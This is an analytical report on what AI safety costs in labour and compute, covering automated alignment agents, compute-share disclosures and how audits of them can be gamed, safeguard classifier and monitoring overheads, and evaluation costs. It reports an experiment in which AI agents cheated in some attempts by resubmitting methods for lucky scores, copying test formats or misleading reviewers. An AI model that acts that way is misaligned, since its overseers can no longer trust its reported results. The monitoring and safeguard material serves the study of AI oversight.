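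Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety. The assessment is still the closest look that an outside group has published at how AI changes research labour inside one of these companies, but its headline number describes progress in capabilities, and it gives no figure for hours saved on safety or any other work.

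In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates the effect on labour. Cotra argues that progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if overall progress doubles without faster growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, and output is proportional to the square root of each, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the present figure at around ten times. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

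That calculation assumes that research compute didn't grow along with labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have good reason to give them more chips. His formula makes software progress proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Progressing 2.5 times as fast with the same compute therefore takes 5.3 times as much labour, but if compute rises in step with labour, it takes only 2.5 times as much. On this view, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. Tadepalli's argument is mainly about Anthropic's incentives, so it doesn't settle how much compute its researchers actually got. But it does mean that converting a doubling of progress into person-hours requires knowing how many chips the researchers had.

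Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses a claim about one of Anthropic's models, contains a measure that could replace the person-hour. It defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as the point where the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI help and having employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast without AI. By that measure, 100 hours with AI help would equal 400 hours without it. In principle, this allows comparisons between 2022 and 2026, but nobody can observe the same company without AI, so the conversion rate comes from staff estimates or from arguments like Cotra's.

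Specialists have misjudged the rate of change before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Agents as alignment researchers

The best direct evidence on safety work comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to correct ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and wrote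 the code. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general tasks. The agent then tried again.

The researchers also asked 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety to propose methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

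An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. The gap per job is much smaller than the gap per hour because the agents work for many more hours. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200 and produced one untested idea. The $960 excludes the preliminary literature review and the chips for training. Training alone took around 75 GPU-hours per fault, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault at half an hour per method.

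Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, since the people couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates the agents' performance. The hourly prices leave out a good deal of work by the people who chose the faults, checked that the benchmarks measured them, and built the system in which the agents worked. For a developer that had none of this in place, those hours might be the largest part of the cost.

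In a smaller trial on a model closer to a real product, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The agent came within 7 points of that score in about 60 hours, which suggests that some of this labour could become very cheap. But the agent was improving the model against that same audit, and full alignment training has to deal with many problems that the audit doesn't cover.

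Checking the agents also takes work. Monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, while others tried to copy the test's format or mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating ended up in the reported results. The work was unusually easy to check because a benchmark scored every method. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that much alignment research depends on fuzzy judgements, where people and agents could both miss the same systematic errors and become wrongly confident that a model is safe. A developer that spent fewer hours checking such research would report a lower alignment tax, but part of the saving would come from doing less safety work.

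### Why old labour records mislead

Suppose a safety team wants to train a model to ignore instructions hidden in web pages. The team did a similar job two years ago without agents and kept good records. All the figures here are invented.

| | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours designing tests | 100 | 100 |
| Person-hours trying methods | 400 | 20 |
| Person-hours checking the result | 100 | 130 |
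| **Total person-hours** | **600** | **250** |
| GPU-hours for experiments | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| GPU-hours to run the agents | 0 | 4,000 |
| **Total GPU-hours** | **1,000** | **10,000** |
| Cost at $150 and $2 an hour | $92,000 | $57,500 |

Agents try many more methods than people could, so the experiments take six times as much computing, and the agents also need chips to run on. Checking takes longer because people have to understand a method none of them wrote. A manager who planned the new job from the old records would set aside 2.4 times the staff time it needs and only a tenth of the computing it needs.

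The new way is cheaper at these prices. It saves 350 person-hours, worth $52,500, but uses 9,000 more GPU-hours, so the old way becomes cheaper once a GPU-hour costs more than about $5.83. A company short of chips could reach that point without any change in the market price, if it could earn more by using the same chips for something else.

Dividing the old total by a general speed-up doesn't fix the estimate. If staff say that AI makes them four times as productive, the manager would budget 150 person-hours, which is 100 too few. In this example, agents make one stage twenty times faster, leave another unchanged and make checking take 30 percent longer. Suppose a different safety job also took 600 hours without agents, with 60 for designing tests, 60 for trying methods and 480 for checking. With the same changes at each stage, its total would rise to 687 hours. To predict that, the manager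 would need the old hours broken down by stage, but a log of total hours per project doesn't include that breakdown.

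## Measuring safety's share of research compute

Chip time is easier to measure than people's time. The software that assigns jobs to a developer's chips logs who started each job, which chips it ran on and for how long, so nobody has to estimate this from memory. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The research compute share is the chip-hours spent on safety divided by all the chip-hours spent on research and development. Someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety work and which chips belong in the total. OpenAI settled neither question when it made the best-known promise to devote a share of compute to safety.

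### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI said that over those four years it would devote to the problem 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then.

Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same month, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team, who said that the team's allocation had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI had published no running count that could confirm or refute their account. In August 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the commitment as at least 20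 percent of computing resources for safety efforts across the whole company. This version covers many more kinds of work than the original promise and drops the reference to compute secured by July 2023.

The dropped phrase made a large difference because OpenAI's computing capacity grew quickly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts that capacity at 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. OpenAI could have kept its original promise in full by giving the problem a fifth of its 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, which was only about 2 percent of its capacity at the end of 2025. The promise left unclear whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the promised amount larger.

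### Anthropic's week in July

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20 went to safety research. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers this figure conservative because the company did not count work as safety research if it also improved capabilities, and because it left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, programs that check requests and answers for misuse.

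Safety's share could depend heavily on how joint work is counted. Suppose, for illustration, that another 10 percent of that week's research compute went to training that made models both safer and more useful. Counting everything with a safety benefit would then raise safety's share from 6 to 16 percent. Anthropic's 6 percent is therefore a lower limit, if staff labelled the jobs correctly.

Two press reports agree that safety received 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute, but they disagree about what a second figure in the disclosure, 12 percent, measures. According to EconoTimes, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of the research compute, in which case safety's share of AI-driven research could be anything from zero to a half. IT之家 instead gives 12 percent as safety's share of AI-driven research, twice its share of research compute overall. AI-driven research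 could then have used at most half of the research compute, since 12 percent of anything larger would exceed the 6 percent that went to safety in total. EconoTimes' version fits one policy that Anthropic discussed, a limit on the share of compute available to AI research agents, because such a limit would require knowing that share, but this is weak evidence.

One week of data is enough to show the rough size of the category. Unless that week was very unusual, safety-only research at Anthropic took a small fraction of research compute in mid-2026, well under a fifth. The measurement also shows that a frontier developer can produce this figure from its own records.

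A measurement from a single week can't show a trend, and it could easily miss the average. Safety work may be concentrated before a release, when testers need chips urgently. Suppose that in a 13-week quarter, safety takes 15 percent of research compute in the three weeks before a release and 4 percent in the other ten. The average is about 6.5 percent, but a one-week measurement would give either 4 or 15. A large training run can also lower safety's share without anyone doing less safety work. If safety uses 6 units of compute out of 100 and the company rents another 50 for training, safety's share falls from 6 to 4 percent.

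Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together. IT之家 reports that the company regards the measurements as prototypes, and that comparing developers would require common methods and independent checks.

Epoch AI's work on chip use shows that a developer's total compute can vary with which chips are counted. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's compute bill includes the chips they use to do so. Until 2026, OpenAI neither paid for nor counted the chips that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks that whether it counts such chips may change its estimates of either company's compute by 10 to 25 percent. At Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to say which chips serve frontier AI and which serve the parent company's ordinary business. Using research compute as the total avoids the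 problem of cloud sales, since the chips used for those sales serve customers, but it doesn't help much with separating frontier AI from ordinary business at Google and Meta.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. The terms of their access will affect what they can report. For its autumn assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. An auditor with the same rights could at least tell readers when a safety share was based on records withheld from them.

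### From a log of jobs to a published share

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that developers should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland, who claims only medium confidence, wants this mainly to slow AI down. A company could agree to almost any limit on its research and then evade it by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same records would provide the data for a cost estimate and would be needed to enforce a fixed safety share like the one in Gan's economic model. A week later, Dean and Larsen described how a company could produce such a report.

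The company first logs every job, or "workload", with the number of chip-hours it used, and classifies it as research and development, serving customers, running models for the company's own staff, or monitoring. For a research job, the log also includes the code and datasets, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started. The record of what started each job matters when an agent launches hundreds of small experiments, because an experiment's purpose may be obvious only from the task that the agent received. For customers' use, the company records whether it later trains on the results. It also logs the text of the exchange, unless it has agreed with the customer not to keep it.

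Next, the company converts chip-hours to a common unit. Epoch AI's method divides each chip's specified number of 8-bit operations per second by the Nvidia H100's 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2, which may have made up over half of Anthropic's capacity in late 2025, counts as about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as 2.53.

Converting chip-hours to H100 equivalents can change safety's share considerably if safety researchers get the older chips. For example, if safety research used 100,000 hours on Trainium2 chips and capabilities research used 900,000 hours on GB200s, safety would have 10 percent of the chip-hours but only 2.8 percent of the compute in H100 equivalents. The 2.8 percent figure still depends on manufacturers' specifications, which overstate the compute a job gets when its chips are waiting for data.

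The company then uses AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen use the strict rule described earlier, which counts work with any capabilities benefit as capabilities work. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use. An invented disclosure shows what a company would report.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
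|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% |

Dean and Larsen add the last row to capabilities research, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent. "Other research", the category closest to safety research, makes up 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research. That is about 5.9 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's figure for July. The disclosure is only an illustration, so the similarity is not independent evidence.

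In this example, idle compute is nearly twice the size of the other-research category. If a company reported 7 percent of its chips as idle while a little over half of those chips were running capabilities experiments, the hidden experiments would use as much compute as the entire other-research category.

The company would publish its figures, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Reporting this often would greatly reduce the problem of unrepresentative weeks. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in the safety framework that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires of developers, then move them to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that this would prompt companies to check their figures more carefully, because chief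 executives could be punished for false statements.

### Gaming the figures

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think the basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They list seven kinds of attack and worry particularly about two that can happen without anyone intending to deceive. One is using external compute, or chips that the company's log doesn't cover. A developer might pay a contractor for training data and never record the chips the contractor used to generate it. The other is misclassifying capabilities work. A team that trains a model to find security flaws may sincerely call the project safety research, even though the training also makes the model better at programming. Dean and Larsen want companies to state in each report that they are doing neither. Executives might also lie, or staff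 might conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

Outside estimates of a company's total compute are too imprecise to reliably reveal chips missing from its log. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 based on its reported electrical power, and 1.64 million based on its reported cloud spending. These estimates are close, but the 90 percent range around the first runs from 1.25 to 2.19 million, so a company of that size could leave 100,000 chips out of its log without the total looking wrong. For Anthropic, the two kinds of evidence disagreed. Its reported cloud spending in 2025 was about 42 percent of OpenAI's, while OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity. Cheaper chips might explain part of the gap, as might growth concentrated late in the year.

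Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even when a company has strong reasons to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose. In their example of a slowdown, capabilities work falls from 66 percent of all compute to 20 percent, and an error of 6 percentage points could not hide a change that large.

With an error of 6 points, the 4 percent reported for other research could be anything from zero to 10 percent, which would make the figure almost meaningless. The error might instead be proportional to the size of each category, but that barely helps. If a company counted 6 percent of its capabilities research as other research, that would shift 3.8 percent of its total compute, so nearly all of the reported 4 percent could be relabelled capabilities work. Anthropic's 6 percent is also vulnerable to small errors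 in larger categories, because it is a share of research compute only. If research takes 60 percent of the company's compute, safety research takes 3.6 percent of the total.

Without a cap on capabilities compute, a company has less reason to relabel it as safety compute. Anthropic faced no cap in July and chose a rule that makes its safety share look smaller. However, a company with a reputation for safety might also be tempted to count too much of its compute as safety.

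Spot checks suit a small category better than an audit of the total. Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to appear. If 10 percent of that category's compute was really capabilities work, 30 independent draws would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time. At 2 percent, they would include one about 45 percent of the time. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from its description. The sample also would not detect chips missing from the log or safety research filed under capabilities.

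### What 6 percent might cost

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Estimating safety research's share of the quarterly total requires several assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure spending, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | Josh You's figure |
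| Research's share of that spending | 50–70% | Assumption |
| Safety's share of research compute | 6% | Anthropic's count for one week; an assumption for the other twelve |
| Price of safety compute | Same as the average for all compute | Assumption |
| **Spending on compute for safety research** | **$300–420 million** | Multiplication |

At the top of the range, Anthropic would have spent nearly as much on safety research compute in three months as it spent on all compute in 2023.

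The assumption about research's share of spending is probably the weakest. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, which supports a figure above 50 percent for that year. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose about twelvefold, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Josh You finds that compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so serving customers may well have taken a growing share of it. If research's share had fallen to 30 percent, the estimate for safety would drop to $180 million. Neither Nolan's account of the share-offering documents nor a report on them by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), divides the spending between research and serving customers.

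The week in July also came near the start of a quarter in which spending on compute and infrastructure rose by more than three-quarters. According to 钛媒体, this spending was $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second. Nolan gives second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion, which implies spending of about $5.6 billion in that quarter. If safety teams kept the same number of chips while the rest of research expanded, their share would have been below 6 percent by September.

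Part of the rise reflected higher prices. About $5 billion of the quarter's spending was for compute under short-term commitments, which, according to a company statement quoted by Nolan, "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year deals. This affects the estimate because Anthropic measured safety's share of compute, while the table applies that share to spending. If research takes 60 percent of the spending, the table's method gives $360 million for safety. Assuming short-term compute costs twice as much as the rest (the price gap in the filing may be larger or smaller), the figure could range from $270 million, if safety teams used only the cheaper compute, to $540 million, if they used only the more expensive kind.

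Anthropic left its safeguard classifiers out of the 6 percent. If they used 4 percent of all compute, as in Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, they would cost another $400 million a quarter, roughly doubling the total.

The research figure alone, $360 million, is large compared with plausible labour costs. If Anthropic had 500 full-time safety researchers, each working 450 hours in the quarter at $150 an hour, they would cost about $34 million, roughly a tenth as much. Both the headcount and the pay are guesses, and people at frontier developers often earn far more than $150 an hour once their shares are included. Still, compute seems to make up a much larger part of the cost here than it did for InstructGPT, where Leike's account suggested that most of the cost was labour.

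## The compute cost of running safeguards

A safeguard that checks a model's work uses chips for as long as the model runs. Developers usually report this as compute overhead, the compute a safeguard uses as a percentage of the compute used for the work it checks. If a model uses 1,000 GPU-hours answering requests and a filter uses another 50 checking them, the overhead is 5 percent.

Most safeguards cover only part of what a company runs, so the cost to the whole company also depends on coverage:

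*total overhead = coverage × overhead on the covered part*

Coverage here means the share of compute a safeguard applies to, which can differ greatly from its share of requests. Suppose a filter with a 20 percent overhead covers one request in ten, but those requests are long programming jobs that use 40 percent of the compute. The total overhead is 20 percent of 40 percent, or 8 percent, while using the share of requests would give only 2 percent. A company with several safeguards can calculate this for each one and add up the results.

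### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

In August 2026, OpenAI expanded the monitoring of its most capable models while pausing some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and says it varies substantially between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its parameters.

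If the monitored work made up 25 percent of OpenAI's compute, the total overhead would be 0.25 × 20 percent, or 5 percent. OpenAI didn't publish the actual share, but it said the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools, such as a program for running code. It also covers all tool use by Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

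Inference is only part of a reinforcement learning run. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then uses the attempts' scores to adjust the model's parameters. If generating the attempts takes 70 percent of a run's compute, monitoring that adds 20 percent to inference compute adds 14 percent to the run's total compute.

Coverage has grown since August. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended the monitoring to all the model's tool-using work for customers, "with significant compute cost". If that raised coverage from 25 to 60 percent, total overhead would rise from 5 to 12 percent, even if monitoring each job took no more compute than before. This assumes that customers' work takes as much compute to monitor as OpenAI's own, and the company has given no separate figure for customers' work.

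It is also unclear who pays for the overhead. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI would not bill customers for it, but that was before the monitoring covered customers' use of Astra.

### How Anthropic's classifiers became cheaper

Anthropic's misuse classifiers have the best-documented overhead of any safeguard at a frontier developer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that the first version added 23.7 percent to the cost of inference. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds roughly 1 percent.

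The first version needed a lot of compute because it ran extra language models alongside the main one. In other work from 2025, Anthropic estimated that using its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25 percent. It also tried reusing the main model's own calculations, and its best method added only about one layer's worth of compute. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, so for a model with 50 layers that each use the same compute, this would add about 2 percent.

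Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the relative cost of four systems, with the previous generation set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | One classifier for requests and a smaller one for answers |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | A single classifier reads each answer together with the request |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | A small classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one |
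| Production system | 3.5 | A probe replaces the small classifier |

The first change made the system more robust but raised its compute cost, because a larger model now had to read the answers. The next change cut that cost by a factor of 5.4. A newer classifier model and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a threefold reduction, and the cascade contributed roughly another factor of two.

The probe then reduced compute so much because it screens traffic using almost none of its own. Let the compute needed to run the larger classifier on all traffic be 1. The small classifier needs about a third as much and reads everything, while the larger one reads about a tenth of the traffic, so the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that. A probe does the same screening by applying a simple formula to numbers that the main model has already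 computed while writing its answer. For example, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Since the probe adds so little compute and the larger classifier reads only the 5.5 percent of traffic that the probe passes on, the system uses about 0.055, an eighth as much as the cascade.

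The paper's headline fortyfold reduction in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the previous generation, compute fell by a factor of about 29. If the previous generation had an overhead of 23.7 percent, the new system's would be 0.8 percent, which agrees with Anthropic's rough figure.

The two published percentages are still measured against different models. The 1 percent is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, whereas the month-long trial of the new system used traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic charges less for Sonnet models than for Opus models. If Sonnet also takes less compute to run, the same classifiers would add a larger percentage to its compute. For example, a classifier that uses 2 units of compute per answer adds 20 percent to a model that uses 10 units and 4 percent to one that uses 50. A developer's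 percentage overhead can therefore fall just because its main model gets bigger.

*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a language-model processor that also reviews developers' safeguards, argues that each such saving brings a loss elsewhere. This fits Anthropic's last step, as the production system refused 0.050 percent of real traffic, compared with 0.036 percent for the cascade, or 14 more refusals per 100,000 requests. But the claim is too strong for the whole sequence, because the previous generation used far more compute, refused 0.073 percent, and had serious weaknesses that testers found more often.

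If serving customers took 40 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an overhead of 23.7 percent on that work would cost about $950 million a quarter, and 1 percent would cost about $40 million. Dean and Larsen's invented disclosure gave safeguard classifiers 4 percent of all compute, which would be about $400 million. The real total could be higher than $40 million, because the classifiers with the 1 percent overhead deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and filters for other kinds of misuse would add to it.

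The 1 percent figure also leaves out the labour of reducing the system's overhead. Outside testers alone spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final version. Developers can spread that labour over every answer the model gives, so a small reduction in overhead is worth a lot of engineering time if the model is widely used.

### OpenAI's safety reasoning

OpenAI uses a model called Safety Reasoner to check content against written policies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of total compute in some launches.

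The 16 percent figure for safety reasoning is a share of total compute, so it understates the overhead. Measured against the other 84 percent, the overhead is 16 ÷ 84, or 19 percent. That is almost the same as the 20 percent overhead OpenAI reported for monitoring, which is 16.7 percent as a share of the total. OpenAI doesn't specify what "total compute" includes. If it covers more than running the product, the overhead on the product itself was above 19 percent.

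The 16 percent figure is also a maximum from around the time of a launch. OpenAI says it often starts with stricter policies and a relatively large amount of compute, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. If safety reasoning took 16 percent in a product's first month and 4 percent in each of the next eleven, and use stayed constant, the average for the year would be 5 percent.

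OpenAI limits the compute it uses by having small, fast classifiers choose which content Safety Reasoner checks. In some cases it also lets the user see the answer before the check has finished, which shortens the wait but doesn't save compute.

### Converting lost ability into compute

Safety training can increase the compute needed for inference without adding any safeguard. If the training makes a model worse at a task, the developer may be able to restore its performance by having it try more than once. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike measures the performance tax as the extra inference compute this takes.

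The overhead formula applies here too. In Leike's example, a model needs four attempts on 10 percent of tasks. The three extra attempts on those tasks increase total compute by 30 percent, so the tax is 30 percent, not the 40 percent Leike gives.

This measure has the advantage that a company can price it. Leike thinks even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch to another developer's model.

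Recent measurements of lost ability imply much larger taxes, at least for small models. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets in turn. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table converts their results into compute, generously assuming that every attempt has the same independent chance of success and that a perfect checker picks out any correct answer.

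| Safety dataset | Accuracy after safety training | Attempts needed to reach 57.8% | Implied tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 2 | 100% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 4 | 300% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 5 | 400% |

With a perfect checker, the developer could stop as soon as an answer was right, which would reduce the tax. For STAR-1, only the 59.3 percent of questions that the model got wrong the first time would need a second attempt, so the tax would be about 59 percent.

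In practice the conversion could easily fail. The model may now be unable to answer some questions however many times it tries, in which case extra compute cannot restore the old score. Checking is also hard for many tasks that customers care about, such as writing a report. Attempts can also differ in length. DirectRefusal trains the model to reason only briefly before refusing, and if that brevity carries over to mathematics, each attempt would be less accurate and use less compute than before.

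Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training the model on reasoning written by other models, in a style unlike its own. They therefore had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training, and discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task. Average accuracy after training was 48.7 percent with DirectRefusal, 42.3 percent with R1-ACT and 44.1 percent with STAR-1. Safety scores stayed about the same for R1-ACT and STAR-1 but fell from 99.5 to 96.3 percent for DirectRefusal. They also found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, so some of the lost ability may have come from more safety training than the model needed.

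A developer can also protect the model's abilities during training. Leike recalls that mixing ordinary pretraining text into InstructGPT's training mostly removed the drops in its test scores. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains on safety and reasoning examples together and, at each step, compares the parameter changes that the two kinds of examples would make. Suppose the safety change would move the parameters 3 units in a direction that doesn't affect reasoning and 2 units in a direction that makes it worse. The method keeps only the 3-unit move. This protection of reasoning is exact only for very small steps, but the paper reports no loss of general reasoning ability in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

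Both methods use extra compute, since the developer has to generate the rewrites or process reasoning examples alongside the safety ones. But this work happens once per model, not on every task.

### Reserving costly safeguards for the riskiest actions

A developer may be able to afford very expensive safeguards, despite claims that no company could, by using them only for the few actions that might lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard makes an action use 100 times as much compute, perhaps because several separately trained models have to examine it. Using it on every action would be unaffordable, but if it is used only on actions that make up 0.1 percent of compute, the overhead formula gives a total overhead of 0.1 percent × 9,900 percent, or about 10 percent.

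This approach depends on finding those actions, and protecting harmless actions flagged by mistake can cost more than protecting the dangerous ones. Suppose an AI agent takes a million actions of equal cost, 1,000 of which are dangerous. A detector catches 95 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 950 dangerous actions and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 1.1 percent of all actions get extra protection and the total overhead is 108 percent. More than nine-tenths of that overhead goes to protecting harmless actions, while 50 dangerous actions get no extra protection.

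A second check that uses a moderate amount of compute can remove most of the false alarms before the compute-heavy safeguard runs. Suppose this check doubles the compute used for each action it examines, still flags all 950 dangerous actions and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones. About 1,950 actions remain, and the total compute overhead falls to about 20 percent. Anthropic's classifiers follow the same principle, though their second stage uses far less than 100 times the model's compute.

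A developer can avoid having to guess which actions are dangerous by arranging the work so that dangerous actions can happen in only a few places. Companies already do this with money. Only a few employees can make payments, and everyone else has to send them a request. Similarly, an AI agent could have no direct access to a power company's control systems and have to send each command through a heavily guarded service. The developer then knows which actions need the expensive safeguards. This works less well when harm builds up over many ordinary steps, none of which would justify the extra cost.

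Some work can tolerate a high overhead even if safeguards are not applied selectively. Leike suggests that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax might be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers.

### What it costs to run evaluations

Evaluations also use inference compute, but their cost depends on how many tests a developer runs and how often, not on how much customers use the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs AI agents through standard tests, has some of the best public records of these costs. Its tests measure capability in areas such as coding and customer service, so the records cover only one kind of testing rather than a developer's whole safety programme.

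For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks, or a little under $2 per run, where a run is one agent's attempt at one task. The leaderboard had reached 26,597 runs by April 2026, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at about $800, and the total for 242 agent tests, each covering a whole benchmark, at about $46,000. The paper took these costs from the leaderboard's own records after the project had added more tests, so the $46,000 is not an independent reproduction of the $40,000, although Hugging Face calls it one.

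Costs vary widely around the averages. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, testing one agent cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model, how much text it generated and the software that turned it into an agent. Higher spending didn't reliably lead to a better score. One agent cost $2,828 and got 28.5 percent of the questions right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6 percent.

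Repeated runs make testing expensive. Hugging Face cites an agent that succeeded 60 percent of the time on a single attempt, but only 25 percent of the time when it had to succeed on all eight. Running every test in the original set eight times would raise the $40,000 to about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model. Repeated runs matter even more for safety tests than for rankings, because a model that does something dangerous once in eight attempts can easily pass a single trial.

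Researchers have shortened older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 or 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, the largest reduction so far is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents completed. This method is poorly suited to tests of dangerous capabilities because it removes the tasks that almost no earlier model could do, and a developer wants to know whether its new model can do them.

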